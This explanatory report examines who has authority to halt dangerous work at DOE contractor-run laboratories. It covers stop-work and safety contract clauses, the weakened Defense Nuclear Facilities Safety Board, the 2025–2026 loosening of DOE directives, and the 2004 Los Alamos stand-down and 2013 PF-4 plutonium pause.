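Before the 90 days end, the contracting officer must cancel the order or terminate the work, unless the contractor agrees to an extension. Canceling requires the same approval as issuing the order. If the order expires, the contractor must resume work, whereas under the safety clause the room stays closed until the contracting officer authorizes a restart.

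A contractor could receive more money after a stop-work order but no additional fee after a safety order, even if both orders closed a room for the same number of days. If a stop-work order makes the job longer or more expensive, the contractor can ask for an adjustment within 30 days after the stoppage ends. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the adjustment can cover the schedule, the estimated cost, the fee or a combination of them.

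This gives both sides a reason to argue about what kind of stop it was, since the government saves money if the leak was a safety failure by the contractor, and the contractor does better if the government paused a sound project to reconsider its plans. In the example, the stop might fairly be treated as the first kind at the start of the month and the second kind later, once the laboratory has removed the danger and only the department's decision is holding up the work.

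Under the purchasing rules, a contracting officer "may", but need not, include the stop-work clause in a negotiated contract (GovInfo, 2015). Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab both have the version for cost-reimbursement contracts. Different rules would apply if the department had hired a construction firm directly, at a fixed price, to rebuild the room. The contracting officer could suspend construction for a reasonable time, and the firm could claim its extra costs, but not profit, if the suspension lasted unreasonably long.

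### Ending the contract or withholding money

If the department no longer wants the computer and officials have decided to terminate, the instructions forbid them to use a stop-work order as a substitute for termination.

The government can terminate for convenience, which means ending all or part of a contract in its own interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The Energy Department's rules on *Termination of Contracts* require every management and operating contract that reimburses costs to include a clause granting this power. The clause also lets the government terminate for default, when the contractor has failed to do what it promised.

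Termination for convenience is the government's broadest power under the contract, but it is poorly suited to stopping work in a single machine room. The two sides have to settle the contractor's costs, deal with subcontractors and account for government property. If the government ended the whole contract, it would also have to find someone else to manage the laboratory. A partial termination could remove the computer project and leave the rest of the laboratory running, but the same company would still be in charge of the building with the leaking pipes.

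The department can also take a project away without ending the contract. Jefferson Lab's contract includes a clause on withdrawal of work, and such clauses typically let the department give a task to another contractor or to federal employees. Moving the computer to a different operator might solve a management problem, but the computer would keep running.

The department can also stop work gradually by withholding money. It commits funds to these contracts over time, and a contractor normally does not have to continue beyond the amount committed. GovInfo's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts* lists standard clauses on authorizing work, committing funds and making the contractor's fee conditional. If the department or Congress stops funding the computer, the laboratory will eventually have to shut it down.

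Withholding money is more useful for ending a project than for stopping work in an emergency. The laboratory may already have enough to run the computer for months, and it needs some money to make the room safe. Reducing the contractor's fee is even less direct, because the contractor can accept the lower fee and keep working.

### Has the rewriting of the purchasing rules changed these powers?

An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to simplify the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies first adopted temporary replacements for its parts, and the government is now rewriting the permanent rules. So far, the changes have affected paperwork more than the power to stop work.

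The temporary version of FAR Part 42 moves the instructions on stop-work orders from section 42.1303 to section 42.1003. It leaves the stop-work clause itself unchanged, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42* (Koses, 2025), a memorandum for the government's central purchasing agency. *FAR Part 42 Crosswalk*, a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that a superior still has to approve each order. The main change to the wording of that requirement is that "shall" becomes "must".

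Agencies have switched at different times. Pentagon contracting officers have used the temporary instructions since March 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026). The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025) shows that the department adopted a different part, on special contracting methods, in November 2025. A laboratory's contracting officer faces the same approval requirement for stop-work orders under the old instructions and the new ones.

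The permanent rule on termination is further along. In June 2026 the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the purchasing rules, proposed keeping the government's right to terminate for convenience. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Parts 3 and 49* (2026) would cut the contractor's time to submit a settlement proposal from one year to 90 days, and the time to list leftover property from 120 days to 60. It would also make audits of settlement proposals optional. These changes might let the department settle the bill faster if it canceled the computer project, but the council stated that the revised clauses would create no new termination rights.

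The council has not yet proposed a permanent version of the stop-work instructions. They were not in the first group of proposals, which Government Executive (2026) listed in June, or in the second, from September. The law firm Wiley expected the last group before the end of 2026 (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). The Energy Department's safety clause is in the department's own supplement to these rules, and its current text dates from December 2000.

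### Stopping work for other reasons

Many people have some power to stop work when it poses a physical danger. In the machine room, they include the technician, the electricians, the supervisor, the director and the contracting officer. At Brookhaven, they also include any Energy Department employee. Most of them do not need permission from the person who wants the job finished.

Far fewer people can order work to stop if nobody is in physical danger. Suppose a scientist discovers that the computer is running a simulation with the wrong data and will produce misleading results. Part 851 defines a workplace hazard as a physical, chemical, biological or safety hazard that could cause illness, injury or death. Bad data does not fit that definition, so the scientist has no right under the rule to stop the computer. A federal inspector who agrees with the scientist cannot use the safety clause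 either.

The scientist has to persuade the laboratory's management, which can stop the simulation for any reason. The inspector has to persuade the contracting officer, who needs a superior's approval for a stop-work order. More senior officials can cut the funding. If the director and the contracting officer both want the simulation to continue, the scientist and the inspector can object or appeal to someone higher up, but they have no authority to stop it.

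## Who checks the contractor's safety decisions?

Stopping unsafe work depends on someone noticing the danger. At the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, the contractor checks its own work, and the department checks it through a field office and a headquarters assessment office. Both the contractor and the department can halt a job. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate federal agency, monitors both but can only advise them.

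### Checks by the contractor and the department

Each contractor runs an assurance system, a program of inspections, audits and records meant to find problems before a federal inspector does. The field office relies heavily on the system's reports, which saves federal labor. But if the contractor doesn't look for a problem, or rates it as minor, the government may not hear of it.

The field office also has facility representatives on site. These federal employees cover particular buildings, watch the work, read the operators' logs and talk to the crews. The head of the field office designates and directs them under a Department of Energy order on incident reporting.

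These representatives are not always there. When funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026, the department furloughed most of NNSA's federal staff, while its contractors kept running nuclear operations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), whose staff kept working, wrote that this was the first such furlough in recent history.

The Office of Enterprise Assessments, at headquarters, inspects sites and investigates violations that can lead to fines. It is separate from the offices that need the contractor to produce something, but it is part of the department, which can decide who sees the office's work. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary called for a special 120-day study of the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The office finished its report, but by late April 2026 the department had not given it to the Board.

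### How a safety basis works

A safety basis is the analysis of a nuclear facility's hazards and the limits within which the facility may operate. Under the department's nuclear safety rule (10 CFR Part 830), the contractor writes the safety basis and the department approves it.

The contractor's engineers list what could go wrong, such as a fire, an earthquake or an accidental chain reaction. They estimate how much radiation would reach workers and neighbors, and choose equipment and procedures to prevent that exposure. They turn those choices into operating limits. For example, a room might be allowed to hold plutonium only up to a certain mass, and only while its sprinklers and ventilation work. A federal official, often the head of the field office, reviews the analysis and can demand changes before approving it.

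If the sprinklers fail, the operators must follow the steps already written into the limits. They might have to stop bringing in plutonium and shut down the process if they cannot repair the sprinklers within a set time.

Before changing the operation, the contractor compares the proposed change with the approved analysis. It needs federal approval only if the change does not fit that analysis.

Sometimes the analysis turns out to be wrong. An engineer might discover that the storage racks would collapse in a weaker earthquake than the analysis predicted. The contractor must then put the facility in a safe condition, notify the department and evaluate the mistake. It must submit the evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

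The department can also excuse a facility from these requirements. NNSA approved permanent exemptions for two parts of the Pantex warhead plant, the Zone 4 Material Access Area and the Material Staging Capability project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals, but NNSA refused in June 2026 because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes", according to the Board's July report to Congress (2026). The exemptions may be justified, but the Board cannot judge that without the reviews.

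Part 830 applies only to nuclear work, so a laboratory supercomputer in an ordinary building does not need a safety basis.

### Readiness reviews before a restart

A team has to check that the equipment, procedures and people are ready before a new nuclear facility starts and before some existing ones restart. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order from August, contains the current rules. An accident at a Category 1 facility could seriously affect people off the site. At a Category 2 facility the serious effects would stay on the site, and at a Category 3 facility they would stay close to the building.

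The contractor should notify the department about 90 days before the review and submit a plan for the review. A federal review normally takes three weeks, with one week each for reading documents, holding interviews and demonstrations on site, and writing the report. Team members who disagree with the conclusion can add a minority opinion. The contractor must fix the most serious problems before starting and can fix the others afterward under an approved plan. The official with restart authority then sends a memorandum allowing the work to begin.

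That official is sometimes a senior employee of the contractor. In those cases the contractor also conducts the review, but a federal official must agree to the plan.

The new order is looser than the one it replaced, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024). The old order also covered Category 3 facilities. It assigned Enterprise Assessments to independently review startups and restarts as appropriate, and required the department to send the office a copy of each final report. Under the new order, the department "may" send a copy but doesn't have to.

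Under the old order, nobody on a federal review team could assess work they were directly responsible for. The new order keeps this ban for the team leader, but the other members need only follow it "to the maximum extent possible". The full ban still applies to contractor review teams, so the rule is now stricter for contractors than for the government.

After a new order comes out, a contractor with an existing contract stays bound by the old version until the contracting officer amends that contract. For a while, two plants may therefore restart under different rules.

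### What can the Safety Board do?

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after unsafe operations came to light throughout the weapons complex. It is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at these sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

By law, the Board reviews the department's safety standards and how well the sites follow them. It can investigate accidents and dangerous practices, study a facility from design to demolition, station inspectors at the sites, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The Secretary of Energy must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary.

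The Board's main power is to make formal recommendations. The Secretary must respond publicly and write a plan for carrying out any he accepts. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it sends the recommendation to the President, who decides what to do.

The Board has no regulatory authority, and the department need not follow its advice, as Weapons Complex Monitor has noted. For example, the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River buildings that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The Board was worried that an accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could harm nearby workers. It settled for requesting a yearly progress report, and the department missed the April 2026 deadline.

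In March 2026 two senior department officials told the field offices in a memorandum that the Board's staff cannot direct operations and that field offices may disregard any directions the staff give in real time. A Board inspector who sees a crew about to make a dangerous mistake therefore has to persuade a worker, a manager or a federal official to stop the job.

The Board has no authority over non-nuclear facilities, and its functions do not include the safety of the weapons. The law does let it see weapons information it needs to oversee the plants.

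### A board with one member

The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left when his term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term lasts until October 2027, as the only member (Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025)). Lee was still the only member in July 2026. In November the Arms Control Association criticized the White House in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) for not nominating enough members.

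The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board cannot issue formal recommendations and can offer only nonbinding advice. That year ended in January 2026. The main loss is the Secretary's duty to respond publicly to recommendations, which he could always reject. He can ignore a letter from Lee. On April 29 she asked him to respond in writing within 30 days about information the department was withholding, and he had not replied by July 10.

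That letter, from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), lists 12 unmet requests from the Board's staff. In one, the staff asked to review electrical testers at Pantex, because stray current could be dangerous in a nuclear explosive. NNSA supported two meetings, then paused its help while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. By July the department had explicitly denied eight of the Board's requests. At the Nevada National Security Site, the Board could not get unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

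In its March memorandum, the department argued that the Board's staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allows. It told field offices not to give the Board draft standards or information about internal deliberations, and to send doubtful requests to headquarters. It also cited its own responsibility for safety and the need to protect executive privilege.

The department tried similar limits in 2018, and Congress responded by narrowing the Secretary's grounds for refusing access, so he can now refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need access for their work. The Board seems to have the better legal argument on draft standards. The amended law forbids it to publish deliberative information, and that ban would have little purpose if the Board could not receive such information.

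The Board's other source of influence is publicity, which has also shrunk. In July 2026 it suspended publication of many of its routine reports on the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

### Should the department regulate itself?

The Energy Department owns the weapons plants, writes most of their safety rules and judges whether the contractors comply. The Energy Secretary is responsible both for delivering warheads on time and for deciding whether the plants are safe enough to make them. A company with a commercial reactor, by contrast, has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is not responsible for producing the electricity.

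In the 1990s the department nearly gave up this role. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee, led by a former NRC chairman, John Ahearne, and a former head of OSHA, Gerard Scannell. In 1995 the committee recommended that outside agencies regulate nearly all aspects of safety at the department's nuclear sites. The members thought the department's internal rules were confusing and unevenly enforced, and that the public would not trust an agency that judged itself. O'Leary agreed, and the NRC later tested the idea at a few facilities, including one at Berkeley Lab in California. NRC staff concluded that they could regulate these kinds of facilities without major difficulty.

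The department stopped supporting outside regulation under Bill Richardson, who became Secretary in 1998. It argued that the benefits were uncertain and that bringing old buildings up to the NRC's standards could be expensive. It was also unclear whether the department or the contractor would hold the license, and an outside regulator might interrupt weapons work. The Safety Board also opposed outside regulation of the weapons sites. Congress never passed the law needed for outside regulation. In 2002 it instead told the department to write its own enforceable worker safety rules, which became Part 851.

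The pilot tests covered relatively simple facilities, so they did not settle the matter. The department's objections were stronger for a plant like Pantex, with its classified work and nuclear explosives, than for a science laboratory with small amounts of radioactive material.

Since 2025 the department's role as a regulator has grown. In May of that year President Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of having them running by July 4, 2026. Private companies are building the reactors, some outside the national laboratories, and the department, rather than the NRC, approves them. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer working on the program, told industry executives that its job was to make sure the government was "no longer a barrier".

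### Reactor and worker safety rules

The department rewrote its internal orders on reactor safety to speed up these approvals, and gave the new versions to the companies before the public could see them. The department must ask for public comment before changing a federal regulation, but it can change its own orders privately. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) compared more than a dozen new orders with the old ones and found that the department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

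Some of the cuts removed substantive requirements. The old orders required each critical safety system to have its own engineer, who had to understand how it worked and how it could fail. They also required operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it was already below the legal limit. The department replaced a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with a recommendation that operators avoid them. It also replaced seven security directives, more than 500 pages in all, with one 23-page order.

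The department told NPR that it had removed unnecessary rules without reducing safety, and called the requirement for an engineer on each system an "unnecessary burden". It published the orders about a month after NPR's report. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, agreed that the radiation principle was worth reconsidering, because operators had often applied it too strictly. But she thought the department should have discussed the changes in public.

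In January 2026 the department also proposed changes to Part 851, the worker safety rule, for work under its Office of Nuclear Energy. The proposal would drop some industry standards that the department considers too conservative, and some requirements for individual approval of contractors' safety programs, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026). It would also clarify that Part 851 covers operations the department authorizes on land it neither owns nor leases, which could bring more workers under the rule. None of the changes Nuclear News lists would remove a worker's right to stop dangerous work.

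The department said the proposal would not reduce worker protections, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), a federal office that represents small businesses. The comment period closed on February 20.

### Fewer reviews of construction projects

The Department of Energy first loosened its oversight of the laboratories in construction. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright let laboratories approve their own projects costing less than $300 million, up from $50 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, he limited the department's independent reviews to certain stages. He also told the laboratories to use a simplified way of meeting Part 851 more often on subcontracted construction. The department printed his order in *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* (2025).

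The idea came from the laboratory directors. In *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs* (Zhang, 2025), John Wagner, who runs Idaho National Laboratory, said the extra approvals make sense for very complicated projects but add little for an office building. He also argued that the department used to tell laboratories what it wanted and let them decide how to do it, until contract requirements gradually accumulated.

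Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the committees that fund the department, asked GAO to investigate. GAO reported in July 2026 that the changes could affect 66 of the department's 80 large projects. Most independent reviews could become optional for 41 of them. Many of these reviews deal with cost and schedule, but some check whether a nuclear facility's design is safe.

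GAO found that fewer reviews could let problems go unnoticed for longer. Its evidence is mostly about money, so the effect on safety is harder to judge. In its own analysis, NNSA partly blamed poor contractor oversight for its delay in learning of cost increases at a uranium plant in Tennessee. The Office of Science, by contrast, had improved its project management partly through frequent reviews by outside experts.

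Parts of the department disagree about whether a contractor may hold this approval power. The Office of Science gave it to laboratory directors for 20 projects, including a $150 million supercomputing project at Berkeley, but kept eight others under federal control for reasons that included nuclear hazards and technical complexity. NNSA has kept all 13 of its eligible projects under federal control because its lawyers advised that approving them is an "inherently governmental" function that it cannot hand to a contractor.

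Neither agency had set goals for measuring whether the changes work, and both agreed to GAO's recommendation to set them. The department may also have fewer people to do the remaining reviews. GAO found in a separate report that the department's Office of Project Management lost about 60% of its staff in 2025.

### The directives revised in August 2026

On August 13, 2026, the department announced a much broader revision of its operating directives, under a program it first called Project Velocity. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 revised or canceled directives, 34 of them in the lab's contract, and calls this the first phase. Murray and Kaptur count 46 revised and four canceled. The counts may differ because they treat merged directives differently.

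The department's reason for the revisions is that outdated and duplicate requirements take up scientists' time. The Department of Energy said in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had criticized the complexity of its directives for more than 30 years, and that strong oversight would remain. At least one revision began in the reactor program. The new readiness review order closely follows the wording of one that the Department of Energy (2025) wrote for reactors a year earlier.

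In September, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators objected that the department had shown too little of the technical basis for the changes (nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026)). In November, Murray and Kaptur asked the department's inspector general to find out who had written the changes and whether contractors had too much influence. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also object to the loss of standard injury and incident reports and formal ways to resolve disputes.

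At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, for example, the contract's list of directives gained 25 new or revised orders on August 18 and lost eight. Four of the eight dealt with security and protected information, and one new security order was added the same day. The table shows the orders that matter most for checking safety.

| Order | Subject | Status in Fermilab's contract |
|---|---|---|
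| 226.1B | How the department oversees contractors | Removed August 2025 |
| 231.1B | Environment, safety and health reports | Removed August 2026 |
| 232.2A | Reports of accidents and other incidents | Removed August 2026 |
| 442.2 | Formal disagreements over technical safety questions | Removed August 2026 |
| 227.1B | Independent oversight | Added August 2026 |
| 420.1D | Facility safety | Added August 2026 |
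| 225.1B | Accident investigations | Kept |
| 442.1B | Employee concerns | Kept |
| 450.2 | Integrated safety management | Kept |

The department can therefore still inspect Fermilab and investigate an accident there, but the contract no longer includes the standard orders for reporting smaller incidents, which can give warning of a larger one. Employees can still take a complaint to the employee concerns program, but an engineer who thinks the laboratory has made a technical mistake about safety no longer has a separate process for getting experts to review the disagreement.

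## When has a laboratory been shut down, and what did it cost?

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended nearly all of the laboratory's work. In June 2013 a later director halted most work in PF-4, the building where Los Alamos handles plutonium. Both directors worked for the contractor and gave the order themselves.

| Question | 2004, whole laboratory | 2013, PF-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the danger? | Managers and the field office knew of a series of accidents; a few employees hid what they knew | The contractor, NNSA and the Safety Board had known of problems for years |
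| Who could have stopped the work? | The director or the contracting officer | The director or the contracting officer |
| Who did? | The director, after consulting NNSA and the University of California | The director, after a phone call from NNSA's acting head |
| Who decided on restart? | Laboratory managers for low-risk work; the director and the field office jointly for the rest | The director or his deputies, with federal permission for some of the riskiest work |

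### The 2004 stand-down

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, ordered a stand-down, or suspension of normal work, across the laboratory. He had told the heads of NNSA and its field office the day before, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

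Managers already knew that safety was getting worse. The laboratory had 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. The field office manager, who was also the senior contracting officer, had discussed a series of short stops at individual facilities, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan. After ten other disks went missing in late 2003, a University of California vice president had already told the laboratory to halt certain operations and retrain staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

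Laboratory officials told GAO that in both July incidents, employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. Investigators later found that the two missing disks had never existed. The laboratory had assigned inventory numbers to disks that nobody made, and employees falsified records to hide the mistake. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory.

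The stand-down covered everything except work designated as critical. Over the next few days, the laboratory and the field office divided the work into 384 activities and graded each by the harm an accident or security breach could cause. They rated office work low risk, for example, and work with nuclear materials or classified disks high risk.

| Risk | Activities | Who approved the restart | When work resumed |
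|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | An associate director of the laboratory | All by August 18, 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | The director and the field office manager | All by December 16, 2004 |
| High | 18 | The director and the field office manager | 78% by February 3, 2005; all by May 27 |

The Deputy Secretary of Energy also had to approve work with classified disks. Some urgent work, including explosive tests for weapons programs, continued throughout under special NNSA oversight.

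The laboratory never shut down its supercomputers. Its own scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September, but Lawrence Livermore and other laboratories could still use the machines.

### What the stand-down cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million. NNSA estimated that it cost no more than $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the stand-down.

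The estimates differ mainly in how they treat a partial restart. In GAO's example, a unit has daily labor costs of $10,000 and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once that work resumed, the laboratory counted the remaining $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down. NNSA counted the full $10,000 a day until all the unit's work had resumed, and also included more of the laboratory's overhead.

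Most of the money in both estimates went to wages and overhead that the government would have paid anyway, so the main loss was work that didn't get done. Sandia National Laboratories could not build 300 neutron generators, which every nuclear weapon needs, because it relied on Los Alamos for a component. Los Alamos was late in finishing repairs to a large X-ray machine used for weapons tests. The stand-down also delayed safety work at the Pantex plant, which finished a hazard analysis for one type of bomb about six months late, mainly because it could not get information stored on classified disks.

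Almost all the delayed programs had caught up by the end of fiscal year 2005, according to their managers. Some did so by dropping less important tests or leaving scientists less time to study the results.

The contractor paid little of the cost because NNSA reimbursed nearly all of it. The field office proposed rejecting $14.3 million, including $8 million in pay for the first two days, but that dispute was still open when GAO reported. NNSA separately cut the university's fee by $5.8 million as a penalty for poor control of classified material, according to SpaceWar. A later GAO report noted that the Energy Department had decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition, so the competition was not a response to the stand-down.

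NNSA at first questioned whether the director had the authority to order a stand-down. It then concluded that prudent management of a laboratory can include suspending its work until it is safe and secure.

The safety benefits are harder to measure. Laboratory teams found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. But Los Alamos reported that workers had not followed procedures in at least three serious accidents after the stand-down began. In one, an employee who had inhaled acid fumes went to the hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks. Morale also suffered. Physics Today reported that staff were collecting money for colleagues' legal costs, while a physicist fired over the laser injury was preparing to appeal.

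### The warnings before the 2013 pause

If too much plutonium comes too close together, it can start a chain reaction and release a deadly burst of radiation. Criticality safety analysts calculate how much can safely be in one place. The limit depends on the plutonium's shape, on any water nearby and even on how many people are standing around it, because human bodies reflect neutrons.

Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous. Don Nichols, a former NNSA safety chief, told reporters about an operator who saw that a liquid was approaching a critical mass and switched off the stirrer, which made the problem worse. His account appears in *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom.

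In 2005 NNSA found that the laboratory's criticality program did not meet federal requirements. In July 2013 the Safety Board's chairman sent the Energy Secretary a staff report on what had happened since (Winokur, 2013). In 2007 the contractor discovered that the approved storage limits for PF-4's vault could allow a chain reaction. In 2011 workers broke the rules while moving eight plutonium rods to photograph them. In 2012 a group of Energy Department experts warned that the laboratory was losing its criticality specialists.

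By 2013 the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, with help from three part-time subcontractors, but it had calculated that it needed 17. NNSA later said there had been only one qualified engineer, who was junior. The laboratory had not written the required safety evaluations for 110 of PF-4's 419 operations with plutonium and similar materials. It recorded 15 violations of criticality rules in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012.

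The Board's staff found one of these violations themselves in May 2013. They saw a container in a part of a glove box (a sealed work cabinet) where the rules allowed no nuclear material. Workers evacuated the room, and the contractor later paused operations there. But several workers and production managers argued that nobody had broken a rule.

In June the field office asked the laboratory for a plan to deal with the criticality problems, according to *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 21, 2013*, a weekly report for the Safety Board (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013). The field office did not ask the laboratory to halt work.

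### Who ordered the pause, and who ended it?

Around the same time, four federal safety experts took their concerns to Neile Miller, NNSA's acting head. She told the Center for Public Integrity that she phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. She recalled that he was "reluctant" because he had thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but became more open to her view during the call. He ordered the pause within a day, on June 27. McMillan declined to be interviewed, so this is only Miller's account. It is consistent with a letter that August from her successor, Held (2013), who attributed the pause to "shared laboratory and federal concerns".

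*Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013) reports that workers could still move nuclear material if they needed to make it safe and stable.

Held told the Safety Board that the pause would last until NNSA was "fully satisfied", but that the director or a senior manager he chose would authorize each restart. The laboratory reviewed about 300 procedures and restarted activities one at a time. In November McMillan let subordinates approve some operations with small amounts of material, but he still decided on those with large volumes of plutonium solution himself, according to NNSA (2013). NNSA sent one of its criticality experts to help him.

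A shortage of analysts contributed to the pause and then prolonged it, because the laboratory needed analysts to check the work before it could restart. An engineer takes about 18 months to qualify.

The laboratory was also under pressure to restart. In May 2014 Winokur warned NNSA that McMillan was trying to resume high-risk work without first setting written safety standards for it. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and NNSA's new head, Frank Klotz, visited that year and told the laboratory that restarting was "a very high priority".

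*No Timeline Yet for Restart of Operations at LANL Plutonium Facility* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that PF-4 was still only partly open in September 2014. *LANL in Final Stages of PF-4 Restart Project* (Tabirian, 2016) reported that by mid-2016 the laboratory had reached the final stages of the restart and was seeking the field office's approval for a readiness review of one process. Klotz said in March 2017 that all plutonium work had resumed, but three months later the head of the field office said the laboratory still did not have federal permission to work with plutonium liquids.

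### What the pause cost

A 2013 internal laboratory report estimated that the pause cost more than $1 million a day in lost productivity. At that rate, the loss would have passed $140 million by the time McMillan began delegating restarts in November. The total is unclear, although the Energy Department had generally agreed with GAO's advice after 2004 to make contractors track the cost of any future stand-down.

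The pause also disrupted checks on existing weapons. The laboratory had planned to take samples from 29 plutonium pits to see how they were aging. It did not schedule any of these tests until late 2016, when one failed and it canceled another. Moniz said the existing pits would still work.

Los Alamos also made no new pits for the arsenal during the pause, but it had made none since 2011, two years before the pause began.

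### Do directors act in time?

One view is that a director close to the work will see danger early and stop the work. Nanos acted two days after the laser accident and went much further than the field office had been considering. Managers at Lawrence Livermore also halted work in their plutonium building in January 2005, and the field office there did not let even limited work resume until October.

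But PF-4 is strong evidence that being close to the work does not make a director act early. McMillan's laboratory had years of warnings, and by Miller's account he still needed a call from Washington before he acted. The government was slow too. Its contracting officer could have ordered a stop, and NNSA had identified the problem in 2005. In December 2013 NNSA promised to investigate why the problem had persisted "for so long" before anyone took decisive action.

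The opposite view is that a stop comes too late, covers too much and costs so much that the next director will hesitate to order one. Both stops were late, especially the one in 2013. Only the 2004 stand-down was clearly too broad, because almost nine-tenths of the activities were low risk and resumed within about a month. According to GAO, the 430 urgent problems came from reviews of the 43 riskier activities, so stopping only those activities might have exposed most of the problems at a lower cost.

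The 2013 pause was limited to one building but lasted much longer, largely because the laboratory did not have enough specialists to make the work safe again. In early 2017 it still had only 10 of the 27 criticality engineers it needed. The Safety Board's later review, *LANL Nuclear Criticality Safety Program*, found that the program was still improving slowly and had no firm milestones.

There is less evidence that an expensive stop makes the next director hesitate. Los Alamos paused PF-4 in 2007, three years after the stand-down, to check its criticality limits. McMillan was reluctant to stop work in 2013, reportedly because he thought he could fix the problems without stopping, not because the 2004 stand-down had been expensive. The contractor also lost little money. In 2016, with PF-4 still not fully open, it earned $10.7 million of the $14.4 million fee available for a category that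 included pit work.

A director might still hesitate because of the lost work. Marvin Adams, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos on pits, said in 2017 that he would worry about another safety shutdown because a laboratory cannot easily replace specialists who leave.

### Halts since 2020

Some recent stops at Los Alamos have been narrower. In March 2026 the contractor paused all infrastructure work in the area around PF-4 after its staff found problems with the training of construction managers, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026). Contractor workers in PF-4 also paused their own work when they saw too much material in a glove box, according to another DNFSB report (2026). Neither case shows whether a director would now close the whole building in time.

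A glove box fire at PF-4 in June 2026 was the fourth preventable one since 2023, and most of the building's glove boxes lack the required automatic fire suppression, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026).

A broader halt came in April 2025, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped research at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The laboratory studies Ebola and other dangerous diseases. NIH blamed problems with contract staff and put the facility's director on leave, Gizmodo reported. The facility is not clearly a GOCO, because a government institute operates it, according to the Office of Representative Elfreth. The order also came from above the director, so it is weak evidence about what contractors' directors will do. Almost eleven months later, members of Congress were still asking about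 the facility's status and future, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026).

Closing PF-4 would probably disrupt more work now than it did in 2013. In spring 2025 the contractor began moving the building to round-the-clock operation to make pits, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos plutonium facility moves into 24/7 operations, DNFSB reports* (2025). A director therefore has more reason to try a partial stop first.

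## When did nobody stop the work in time?

Rocky Flats, a GOCO plant about 16 miles from Denver, used to make the country's plutonium pits. Its operator broke environmental laws while production continued. In three other cases, people also had the authority to stop dangerous work and did not use it in time. Two were at GOCO sites, and the third, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, involved a contractor whose advice NASA relied on.

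| Case | Harm | Who could have stopped it | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats, 1980s | Contaminated groundwater, illegally stored waste | Rockwell or the Energy Department | Both wanted production to continue; how much officials knew is disputed |
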